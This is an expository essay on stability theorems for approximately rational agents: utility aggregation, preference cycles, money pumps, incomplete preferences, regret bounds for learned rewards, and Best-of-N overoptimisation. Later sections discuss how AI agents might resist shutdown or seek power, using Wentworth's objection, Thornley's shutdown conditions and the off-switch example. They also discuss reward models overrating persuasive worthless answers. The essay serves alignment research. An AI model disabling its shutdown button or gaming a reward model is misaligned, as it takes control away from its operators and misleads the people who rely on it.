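### Nearly respecting a group's wishes

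*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, by Leandro Nascimento, proves an approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem. The group and its members still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly, and only the requirement to respect unanimous preferences is relaxed. If every member likes x at least as much as y, the group's utility for y can exceed its utility for x by at most ε. This condition holds if and only if the group's utility is within ε/2 of a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights.

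For example, suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a holiday. Ann likes the mountains best and Ben likes them least, but both are indifferent between the lake and the beach. As a couple, they assign utilities of 0 to the mountains, 0.9 to the lake and 1 to the beach. They jointly value the beach 0.1 more than the lake, although neither of them prefers it, so ε is 0.1. The closest weighted sum gives 0.05 to the mountains and 0.95 to both the lake and the beach, so it is off by 0.05 for each option. The error is half of ε because the constant can be set midway between the largest and smallest discrepancies.

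In many standard settings, such as lotteries over finitely many prizes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the worst violation. No stability theorem could give a tighter bound, because the worst violation determines the distance exactly.

When the axioms of Harsanyi's theorem hold only approximately, the group's utilities stay close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but a member's weight may be zero. An exact version of the theorem gives every member a positive weight if the group prefers x to y whenever some member does and no member prefers y. A couple that adopted Ann's utility function and ignored Ben would break this rule whenever Ann was indifferent and Ben was not, yet it would satisfy the relaxed rule for every positive ε.

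### Dropping independence altogether

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, sets no limit on violations of independence. Instead he assumes that preferences are smooth, so that a small change in a lottery's probabilities changes its value roughly in proportion. Near any lottery p, the value V of a slightly different lottery q is then

V(q) ≈ V(p) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) U(xᵢ; p)

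where U(xᵢ; p) is the *local utility* of outcome xᵢ. For small changes, the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser. But its utility function depends on where it starts and, as Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, notes, can change when the risks change by a large amount.

Suppose an agent values a lottery at its average payoff in dollars minus half its variance. If it starts with $0 for certain, it prefers a 1% chance of $1 to a 1% chance of $3, because the larger prize's extra variance outweighs its higher average payoff. If it starts with $2 for certain, it would rather exchange a 1% chance of that $2 for a 1% chance of $3 than for a 1% chance of $1. Its local utility functions at these two starting points rank the $1 and $3 prizes in opposite orders, so no single utility function could predict both choices.

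Some conclusions hold globally even when the local utility functions differ. If every local utility function ranks outcome X above outcome Y, then moving probability from Y to X is always an improvement, even when the move is large, because a large move is made up of many small improvements. A safety argument that relies only on a ranking like this could still hold under large violations of independence. An argument that relies on how the agent trades one risk against another would require a single utility function, or at least a limit on how much the local ones vary.

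### What must still hold exactly

Chambers and Echenique's results require ε to limit every violation, so a low average isn't enough, just as it wasn't for the money pump index. Mazeika and colleagues found an average lottery error of around 5% in the better language models, but this doesn't justify setting ε to 0.05.

A tester can check a few important lotteries without the theorem by finding the agent's indifference point for each one and comparing it with the expected utility. The theorem is useful for untested lotteries, but the tester can apply it to them only with some reason to believe that the agent's violations of the axioms are no larger there than in the test.

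These theorems allow no violations of completeness, transitivity or continuity, because an agent that violates any of them may have no utility function u to compare with ℓ. An agent with a preferential gap might have no preference between a lottery and any chance of the best prize from 40% to 60%, so no single number in that range is the lottery's value. An agent that won't risk immortality for socks at any odds may have no indifference point. And no function can represent preferences that contain even one cycle, so the 1% of triples on which a language model is intransitive are enough to put it outside the theorems, however small its violations of independence.

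## What happens when preferences contain cycles or gaps?

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a utility function for it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. We can still ask how close the agent is to having one, but the answer depends on whether we count the preferences that would have to change or measure how much they would have to change.

### Counting the reversals

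For example, an agent choosing between mugs A, B, C and D might pay $4 to trade B for A, $4 to trade C for B, and $1 to trade A for C. It likes D least, and would pay $9, $8 or $7 to trade it for A, B or C respectively. Three of its six preferences form a cycle, the ones among A, B and C. Reversing any one of those three would leave a consistent ranking, which a utility function could represent.

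Finding the smallest sufficient number of reversals is NP-hard, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, so exact answers are impractical for many large sets of options. Counting cycles of three options is much easier. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, and an option with w wins does so in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Mugs A, B and C have two wins each, so each beats both of the others in one triple. This accounts for three of the four triples, so the fourth must be a cycle.

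When preferences contain few cycles, few preferences need to be reversed to remove them. *Unavoidable patterns* (Fox and Sudakov, 2008) proves that if n options contain t cyclic triples, at most 27√(nt) reversals will remove every cycle. The proof picks an option v that beats many others, loses to many others and belongs to few cycles. It places every option that beats v above v, and every option that v beats below v. A preference conflicts with this order only if some Y below v beats some X above v. In that case X beats v, v beats Y and Y beats X, which is a cycle containing v. The number of reversals at this step therefore equals the number of cycles through v, which is small. The same procedure then sorts the two groups, and so on until the groups are tiny.

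Because of the square root, the share of pairs that must be reversed falls much more slowly than the share of triples that are cyclic. Fox and Sudakov's example shows that no better rate is possible. In a version with 450 options, there are five tiers of 90, and every option beats everything in the tiers below. Each tier has three blocks of 30, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Only 0.9% of triples are cyclic, but removing the cycles takes 4,500 reversals, or 4.5% of all pairs. With 50 tiers of nine options, the share of cyclic triples is 100 times lower, but the share of pairs to reverse is only ten times lower.

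The bound is also too loose to be useful for current language models because its constant is 27, which Fox and Sudakov made no serious attempt to reduce. Reversing half of the pairs is always enough to remove all cycles, since any ranking or its opposite agrees with at least half of them. For 500 options, the theorem improves on this only if fewer than about one triple in 2,000 is cyclic.

A tester can do better by finding a good ranking and counting the preferences that disagree with it. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o predicted its usual answer in 92% of held-out pairs, so reversing about 8% of its preferences should remove every cycle. At least 0.8% would have to be reversed, because a cycle rate of 2.5% means roughly 520,000 three-event cycles among their 500 events, and reversing one preference can break at most 498 of them.

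### Splitting a ranking from its cycles

Counting reversals treats the agent's $1 preference for C over A the same as a $9 preference. Jiang and colleagues' method, known as HodgeRank, takes the sizes into account. Let s(X, Y) be the amount the agent would pay to have X instead of Y, with a minus sign if it prefers Y. HodgeRank chooses the utilities that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

[s(X, Y) − (u(X) − u(Y))]²

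If the data include every pair, each option's utility is its average score against all the options, counting its score against itself as zero. For mug A this is (0 + 4 − 1 + 9)/4 = 3. The others get 2 for B, 1 for C and −6 for D. The cyclic part is what remains of each pair's score after subtracting the difference between the two options' utilities.

| Pair | Score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
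| A over B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B over C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A over C | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| A over D | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B over D | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C over D | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The squares of the scores add up to 227. The ranking part accounts for 200 of that, or 88%, and the cyclic part for the other 27. D clearly belongs at the bottom, but the order of the top three is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues expect this pattern whenever the inconsistencies are mostly local, since a ranking can be trustworthy for options far apart even when it is meaningless for neighbours.

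HodgeRank also leads to a stability theorem for transitivity. The loop sum of three options X, Y and Z is s(X, Y) + s(Y, Z) + s(Z, X). For an agent with a utility function, every loop sum is zero. The averaging formula above implies that the error for a pair X and Y is the average of its loop sums over all n choices of Z (the sum is zero when Z is X or Y). If no loop sum exceeds ε in size, the utilities reproduce every score to within ε, however many options there are. They also put two options in the right order whenever the options' utilities differ by more than ε. For the mugs, the largest loop sum is 9 and the largest error is 3.

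Halving ε halves this bound, whereas halving the number of cycles reduces Fox and Sudakov's bound by only about 30%. The condition is stricter, though, because inconsistent prices like those of the umbrella and the lamp produce a loop sum of $15 even when the preferences contain no cycle. The limit also has to hold for every triple, not just those a tester samples, as with violations of independence.

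Missing comparisons can also hide cycles. A tester might compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. The four answers could form a loop, but a search for three-way cycles would miss it because no three options have all been compared with one another. HodgeRank separates such loops into a component that Jiang and colleagues call *harmonic*.

### How fast does a money pump work?

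The loop sum of $9 equals what a trader can make from the mug owner in one round. The owner starts with C, then pays $4 to swap it for B, $4 to swap B for A and $1 to swap A for C. The money pump index compares such gains with spending on a fixed set of purchases. But if the trader can repeat the round, the number of trades matters as much as the size of each loss.

An axiom violation too small to notice in one trade can ruin an agent that makes thousands of trades. An agent that loses a fraction δ of its wealth on every trade has (1 − δ)^N of its original wealth after N trades. If δ is 0.1%, it keeps about 99% after ten trades, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

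Now suppose the agent accepts each offer only with probability p, and the trader repeats any offer it refuses. Its expected wealth after N offers is (1 − pδ)^N of what it started with:

| Chance of accepting | Left after 1,000 offers | Left after 10,000 offers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% |

Random choice slows a money pump but doesn't stop it. An agent that accepts one offer in ten loses as much in 10,000 offers as a fully predictable one does in 1,000. A noisy agent can also lose money this way without cyclic preferences. If it follows the logit model and is indifferent between two mugs, it will accept nearly half of all offers to pay a fee to swap one for the other, provided the fee is small relative to the noise. A steady loss from trading is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

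Simple precautions limit the damage. An agent that stops trading once it has lost 1% of its wealth will stop after 11 trades. One that remembers what it has owned and refuses to buy anything back pays at most two fees in a cycle of three options.

Foresight alone can prevent such losses, but less reliably. Suppose the fruit trader, which prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, has an apple. It knows that it will be offered cherries, then a banana, then the apple again for a penny. It foresees that accepting the banana would lead it to buy back the apple, which it likes less than cherries. So it takes the cherries and stops trading, without paying anything.

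Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump for agents that look ahead. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fruit trader would get three offers, and accepting any of them would end the dealing:

1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a banana.
3. Swap the apple for cherries.

At the third offer, the agent would take the cherries. The second offer is therefore a choice between a banana and cherries, and the agent would take the banana. That makes the first offer a choice between a banana and an apple minus a penny, so the agent pays the penny. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer version can extract more than $1,000,000 in a single payment, provided the cycle persists as the agent's wealth changes.

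*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises the objection that an agent could look at the whole schedule and stick to a plan. The fruit trader could plan to refuse every offer. But at the third offer it would have to turn down cherries while preferring them to its apple, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference. A designer may not mind, since a spending limit protects an agent whether or not the agent is rational. The limit would leave the cycle in place, though, so the agent still wouldn't have a utility function.

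### A gap is not a small error

A preferential gap can't be treated as indifference plus a small error, though it can look milder than a cycle because an agent with a gap has no preference to contradict. The *sweetening test* improves one option slightly to see whether the agent now prefers it. Any improvement would break an exact tie, but the gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album survived an extra dollar, and it could survive far more.

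Suppose the gap persists when the egg comes with $1,000. A utility function that treated both gaps as ties would have to value the album the same as the egg and the same as the egg plus $1,000. The best compromise values the album halfway between the two, which is off by $500 in each comparison. This error depends on the width of the gap, and collecting more answers won't reduce it.

The same problem appears in choice rates. An agent might always choose the egg plus $1,000 over the egg alone, but choose each of them over the album only half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to choose the egg plus $1,000 over the album every time. The agent falls short by 50 percentage points, far more than the average shortfall Chawla and colleagues measured in any language model.

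Failing a sweetening test doesn't prove that an agent's preferences have a gap, since the agent might instead be indifferent in both comparisons and violate transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which rationality conditions we must assume for such tests to reveal incompleteness. The difference hardly matters for the money pump in the next section, because Gustafsson argues that indifference which survives a small payment can be exploited in the same way as a gap.

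### Does avoiding sure loss require completeness?

The simplest money pump for gaps offers the owner of the egg a chance to give it up for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. An agent with a gap might give up the egg, then pick the egg minus a dollar, and so pay for something it already had. But nothing in its preferences forces it to do so. Gustafsson accepts this, and adds a rule of precaution: don't give up an option for a later choice that might leave you with something worse and can't leave you with anything better. The rule blocks the simple pump, but it makes the agent vulnerable to another one. The owner of the egg now gets four offers, and again accepting any of them ends the dealing:

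1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so it could end up with the album minus $1. To avoid that risk, it would take the album at the third offer. At the second, it would therefore choose between the egg minus $2 and the album, and it might pick either. So if it refuses the first offer, it may end up with the egg minus $2, and it can't get anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. As a precaution, it pays the dollar at the first offer, although refusing all four offers would have left it with the egg for free.

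In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replies that an agent can avoid all such pumps by following a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has refused the album won't later accept the album minus $1, and one that has refused to pay $1 for the egg won't later pay $2. Because the agent knows it will follow this policy, it has no later loss to guard against at the first offer and can keep the egg or take the album without paying.

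If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, the policy never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. Choosing Z would go against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z, in which case, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. Both later options would then be worse than X, so an agent with foresight would have taken X at the start.

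The proof fails if the preferences contain a cycle. Suppose the fruit trader turns down an apple and then has to choose between a banana and cherries. The policy rules out the banana because the trader prefers apples to bananas, so the trader has to take the cherries despite preferring bananas to them. An agent can therefore have gaps in its preferences without sure losses and without acting against those preferences, but this guarantee fails if the preferences contain strict cycles.

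Small lapses in following the policy are less serious. If an agent repeatedly faces the simple pump with a fee of 0.1% of its wealth, and in 1% of rounds forgets its earlier refusal and chooses at random, it pays the fee in about one round out of 200. Over 1,000 rounds, it loses about 0.5% of its wealth. Halving the rate of forgetting would roughly halve the loss.

Gustafsson considers a policy of this kind, which he calls the Conservative Approach, and agrees that it would block the pump if it were rationally required. But he doubts that it is. At the fourth offer, the agent chooses between the egg and the album minus $1, and has no preference between them. The agent could have had the album for free, but that is a sunk cost, and he sees nothing irrational in ignoring it.

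This objection is reasonable as a claim about what rationality demands, but it doesn't settle how an AI system will behave. To show that capable agents will have complete preferences, one would have to show that they won't adopt Thornley's policy, not just that rationality permits them to abandon it. A designer could also train an agent to follow the policy. Thornley therefore has the stronger argument about how AI systems will behave. Whether preferences are complete also matters for other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence assume completeness, although his argument against strict cycles does not.

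Several philosophers had already argued that rational agents can have gaps in their preferences. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, replaces completeness and transitivity with a weaker condition that allows gaps but forbids any cycle containing a strict preference. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to show that an agent with gaps can still choose rationally over time. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, derives conditions under which such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, which is a stronger result than not being forced into a loss. The agent chooses between whole plans and may follow any plan acceptable at the outset.

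John Wentworth objected, in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that this only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan. After that, the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. If the plan is to keep a shutdown button unpressed, the agent will actively stop its operators from pressing it, which is what the preference gap was supposed to prevent.

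Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. An agent offered A, B, and A+ (a slightly better version of A) might pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so we can't infer from its picking B that it prefers B to A+. It isn't indifferent between them either, since a small improvement to one wouldn't settle the choice. But Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe to shut down, and that Thornley's design needs further conditions to ensure safe shutdown. Both points seem right. The agent's preferences do have a gap when it chooses a plan, but operators have to deal with the agent after it has chosen.

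*Why Not Subagents* takes the objection further and argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Suppose an agent has two sets of values and prefers one plan to another only if both sets agree. Tomorrow it will face one of two swaps, each with a 50% chance. The first swap is worth +10 by one set of values and −1 by the other, and the second reverses these values. The two sets disagree about each swap considered separately, so the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing it. But a plan to accept whichever swap comes up has an expected value of +4.5 by both sets, so the agent strictly prefers it to refusing both.

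The agent's preferences would still be incomplete. Accepting only the first swap has an expected value of +5 under one set of values and −0.5 under the other, and the two sets disagree about whether that is better than accepting both swaps. Three of the four plans therefore remain acceptable, and the agent has a reason to reject only the plan of declining both swaps.

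## If two utility functions are close, will the agents that maximise them behave alike?

A stability theorem shows that an agent's utility function is within some distance δ of an ideal one. Two agents whose utility functions are this close can still act quite differently, but δ limits how far each agent's choice can fall short of the best option, as measured by the other's utility function.

### Why the loss is at most 2δ

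Let u and v be utility functions that differ by at most δ on every option. An agent picks a, the option with the highest v, while b is the option with the highest u. Then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − δ ≥ v(b) − δ ≥ u(b) − 2δ

The first and last steps hold because u and v differ by at most δ, and the middle step holds because a has the highest v. So an agent that maximises v loses at most 2δ, measured by u. The loss can reach 2δ if v(a) is δ above u(a) and v(b) is δ below u(b).

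The same bound holds when outcomes are uncertain, because an average of errors no larger than δ is itself no larger than δ. But the bound weakens over long sequences of actions. If v is off by up to δ in the reward at each step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the errors can add up to δ/(1 − γ), and the agent can lose up to twice that. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step allows a total loss of 0.2.

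The bound also means little until we compare δ with the range of the utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if we multiply a reward function by a tiny positive number and by its negative, the two resulting functions are very close but rank courses of action in opposite orders. The 2δ bound still holds for this pair, but it is larger than the difference between the best and worst options, so it rules nothing out.

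### Safety margins

Suppose an ideal utility function rates a safe plan 1.00 and a disastrous one 0.99, and the agent's own function is within δ of it. In the worst case, the agent rates the safe plan 1.00 − δ and the disastrous one 0.99 + δ. It is certain to choose the safe plan only if

1.00 − δ > 0.99 + δ, so δ < 0.005

The difference of 0.01 is the safety margin, and in general a margin must exceed 2δ to guarantee that the agent chooses the safe plan. If δ is 0.006, the agent might rate the safe plan 0.994 and the disastrous one 0.996. It would then choose the disaster and lose only 0.01 by the ideal standard, within the bound of 0.012. This calculation leaves out the losses of the people affected, who might lose everything they have.

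Margins of this size are small compared with the errors that the stability theorems allow. When Chambers and Echenique's ε is 0.02, the utility of a lottery with 11 equally likely outcomes can be off by about 0.07, so a choice between two such lotteries needs a margin of about 0.14 to guarantee that the errors don't change it.

If the agent chooses partly at random, the safe plan needs a larger margin over the disastrous one. Under the logit model with noise τ, the margin must be at least 13.8τ, measured in the agent's own utilities, to keep the probability of choosing the disastrous plan below one in a million. With 1,000 disastrous plans instead of one, it must be at least 20.7τ. Errors in the utilities add 2δ to either figure. With τ = 0.01, the agent in the example would choose the disastrous plan 27% of the time even if its utilities were exactly right.

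Sometimes a smaller margin is enough, because errors that two plans share cancel out. If the agent overrates both plans by 0.3, its choice between them stays the same. This helps when the plans are similar, such as two routes to the same city. But the agent may misjudge the value of following an instruction and the value of disabling its monitoring in unrelated ways.

### Small losses for the agent, large ones for others

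The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed in 1985 that an agent's behaviour can harm others much more than it harms the agent, even when no disastrous option is available. They studied "near-rational" firms that are slow to change their prices and wages. Such a firm loses very little, but the effects on output and employment can be much larger.

The reason is that a function is flat at its maximum. Let π(x) be a firm's profit, W(x) the welfare of other people, and x* the choice that maximises profit, so that π′(x*) = 0. If the firm misses x* by a small amount Δ, then

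- the firm's loss is about −½π″(x*)Δ²;
- the change for others is about W′(x*)Δ.

Halving the error therefore quarters the firm's loss but only halves the effect on others. Economists call the firm's loss second-order and the effect on others first-order.

Tabarrok, in *Marginal Competition*, illustrates this with a monopolist whose product costs $2 to make. At a price of p dollars it sells 10 − p units, so its profit is (p − 2)(10 − p), which is highest at $6. Its customers' surplus, the amount by which the product's value to them exceeds what they pay, is (10 − p)²/2. If the firm sets its price too high, the losses are:

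| Price | Firm's loss | Customers' loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.00 | $1.00 | $3.50 | 3.5 |
| $6.10 | $0.01 | $0.395 | 39.5 |
| $6.01 | $0.0001 | $0.03995 | 399.5 |

In *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* (Mankiw, 1985), a firm must decide whether to reprint its price list after demand falls by 1%. If a 1% price rise would cut sales by 10%, society gains 23 times as much from the new prices as the firm does. If it would cut sales by 2%, society gains over 200 times as much. The firm may therefore reasonably decide not to reprint the list.

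The direction of the error matters to customers. A price 10 cents too low helps them about as much as a price 10 cents too high hurts them, so random errors in both directions nearly cancel out, but systematic errors don't. Tabarrok concludes from the same mathematics that a small push in the right direction costs the firm almost nothing and benefits others a great deal. The same should be true of an AI agent whose designers shift its behaviour slightly towards its users' interests.

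Others suffer a first-order loss only because the firm's best price isn't the best price for them. If W also peaks at x*, then W′(x*) is zero and everyone's loss is second-order. Small errors are therefore much less dangerous when an agent's goals fully match those of the people it affects than when they match only partly. But this reasoning requires a smooth range of choices. When the agent picks between two separate plans, the harm to others may not shrink at all as the agent's error shrinks.

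In smooth problems, an agent's own loss can be far below 2δ. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that the loss depends on both the size of the error and how smoothly it varies between actions. For example, if an action at distance d from the best one is worth ½d² less, and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the agent will choose an action at most L away from the best and lose at most ½L². If L is 0.1, it loses at most 0.005, even if it overrates every action by 10. Anyone else whose payoff changes roughly in proportion to the distance from the best action could still lose an amount proportional to L.

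### Rewards learned from data

When developers train a reward model on human ratings, they are trying to approximate the utility of the people the system serves. The 2δ bound would then limit how much utility those people could lose when the system maximises the reward model instead. But the bound requires a limit on the error for every option, whereas training reduces the average error on the data.

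For example, many systems use *Best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers ranges from 0 to 0.9, and the reward model scores them all correctly. One answer in 10,000 is worthless but persuasive, and the reward model gives it a 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but the system returns the worthless answer whenever it is among the N:

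| N | Chance of returning the worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The worst-case error here is 1, so the 2δ bound gives no guarantee. Similarly, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound on Best-of-N's regret that grows with the reward model's worst-case error. It also finds that a softer version, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, can reduce the damage from a weak reward model.

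In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues show that a sufficiently low average error in a reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They call this an *error–regret mismatch*. Similar problems persist when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

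If every option makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is η, no option's error can exceed η/p, so regret is at most 2η/p. In the example, p and η are both 0.0001, which gives a useless bound of 2. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 20 times lower. A real language model can write so many different answers that p is practically zero.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace p with a measure of how well the original language model covers good answers. If the best answer is one that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts, the coverage number C is 1,000. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below

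¼√(C × ε²)

where ε is the root-mean-square error on the model's own answers. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.08, or eight times the error.

Best-of-N can fall well short of this limit. With a small N, the sample may contain no good answers, but increasing N makes it more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model overrates, which can cause regret that grows roughly as ε√N. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 reduces that regret by a factor of only 100.

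Huang and colleagues also designed a method that reaches the limit up to a constant factor. It multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is the predicted reward, β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as it was originally. The worthless answer would therefore have a probability of at most about 0.11%, however many samples the system draws. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. The cap applies to excellent rare answers too, so caution has a cost, and the best β depends on C and ε, which developers may not know.

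The size of an error doesn't always determine how much harm it does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policies that learn gradually from a reward model. If the reward model gives a mediocre score to a bad answer, training can get stuck on that answer for an arbitrarily long time, even though the best answer has the highest score. Underrating a mediocre answer can speed up training for the same reason. The 2δ argument doesn't account for either effect because it assumes the agent has already found the maximum.

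### When the model of human choice is wrong

To infer what people want from what they do, a system also needs a model of how they choose. Most systems use the logit model, known in this field as *Boltzmann rationality*. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate such a model has to be. They measured its error with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

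Their negative result is that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the choice model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. In a version of their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and we see them choose 0.9. We infer that they like high numbers. In fact they like low ones, but people who like low numbers are a billion times more likely than we assumed to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, they choose a number from it less than once in a million times, so our model is almost perfect on average even though it is completely wrong about the choice we saw.

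Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because the quirk has to coincide with the observed data. They also prove a positive result under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. This rules out someone who goes off vanilla as chocolate becomes more rewarding, then returns to vanilla as chocolate becomes more rewarding still. Under this condition,

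average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.2. Dividing the divergence by four halves this bound.

They also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias when the bias is either discounting the future too heavily or having false beliefs about the effects of one's actions. However, the constants of proportionality can be enormous. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a true discount factor of 0.89 that the system takes to be 0.9, the bound is about 9, which is too large to be useful.

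The experimental results are more encouraging than these constants. Hong and colleagues simulated both biases in small grid worlds. In the video game Lunar Lander, they simulated players with false beliefs and players who were still learning. In all these simulations, small divergences came with small reward errors. They then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed choice model moved closer to this policy.

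Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function best fits the data, which is usually false, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Their own measure of the difference between two reward functions is zero exactly when both rank all policies identically.

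By this measure, a choice model whose probabilities vary continuously with the rewards, such as the logit model, can't guarantee accurate inference after a change in the observed behaviour, however small. For example, a person with τ = 1 who prefers tea to coffee by 0.002 chooses tea 50.05% of the time. If we observed 49.95% instead, we would infer the opposite preference. That error matters little for this person, who hardly cares which drink they get, but someone with τ = 10,000 who prefers tea by 20 would choose it equally often, and choice rates alone can't tell us which person we are observing.

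A slightly wrong discount factor can also be disastrous. Suppose a system assumes a discount factor of 0.9 per step when it infers a person's rewards. It could add a reward of 900,000 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000,000 for leaving it a step later. These cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9, so the addition doesn't change the system's predictions and the data can't rule it out. If the person's discount factor is really 0.901, the two add up to a penalty of 1,000, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions affect the world. In contrast, assuming the wrong τ in the logit model is harmless by their measure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

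The two papers are compatible because they allow different reward functions. Skalse and Abate's result about discounting depends on extreme rewards like those in the room example, and they acknowledge that excluding such rewards might avoid the problem. But it is difficult to make sure that this doesn't also exclude the person's true reward function. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown parameter, such as the location of the landing pad, which excluded almost every other reward function. The experiments are good evidence that inference can be stable when designers already know the form of the reward, but weak evidence about learning human values in general.

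Other work also suggests that the choice model matters a great deal. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the system infers that the nearby one is almost as good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do. Knowing that their average regret will shrink to zero isn't enough to infer their full preferences, because they may reveal little about how they rank the worse options. If they are Boltzmann-rational, their mistakes reveal these rankings, and the paper bounds the worst-case error in terms of how often they visit each situation.

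When several reward functions fit the data, a system can at least avoid choosing one arbitrarily. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the data show only that one policy's value minus another's is between about −0.62 and 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to 0.82, while an arbitrary choice could be off by 1.64. But the person could still prefer either policy, because the range includes both positive and negative values.

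### Worst-case and average-case closeness

Average errors can support a guarantee if we average over the right situations. The argument for the 2δ bound also shows that a person's loss is at most the reward model's average error on what the best policy would do, plus its average error on what the trained policy does. Either can be large even when the average error on the training data is small. In the Best-of-N example, the average absolute error is 0.0001 on the original model's answers but 0.63 on the answers the system returns when N is 10,000.

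Developers can measure the error on the trained policy's behaviour only after training, and further training can lead the policy to new errors. They would also have to check rare behaviour separately. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* observes that, among people, occasional large losses mean a small fraction of a large population will misbehave quite a lot.

A worst-case bound holds whatever the agent ends up doing, but nobody can prove a useful one for most learned rewards. Limiting how far a policy can move from the data, as Huang and colleagues do, is a compromise that makes an average error informative again. It works well when someone can check the agent's answers and discard the bad ones. For an irreversible action, even the 0.11% chance that remained in the example could be far too high.

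## Do warnings about power-seeking and shutdown resistance need perfectly rational agents?

Most of the theorems that warn of shutdown resistance or power-seeking survive small departures from rationality, because an agent can prefer a dangerous choice by a wide margin, just as it can a safe one. If it gains a lot by disabling its off switch, small errors in its utilities will not stop it. Some of the theorems need hardly any rationality at all. The theorems' weak points are mainly their assumptions about an agent's goals, training and environment.

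### Thornley's conditions

In Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button, let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P what it expects if someone presses it. Preventing the press, leaving the button alone and causing the press then amount to three lotteries, with f < g < h:

- Prevent: fP + (1 − f)U
- Leave: gP + (1 − g)U
- Cause: hP + (1 − h)U

The theorem has six conditions:

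- *Option set independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step, and uses this to work out where each action leads.
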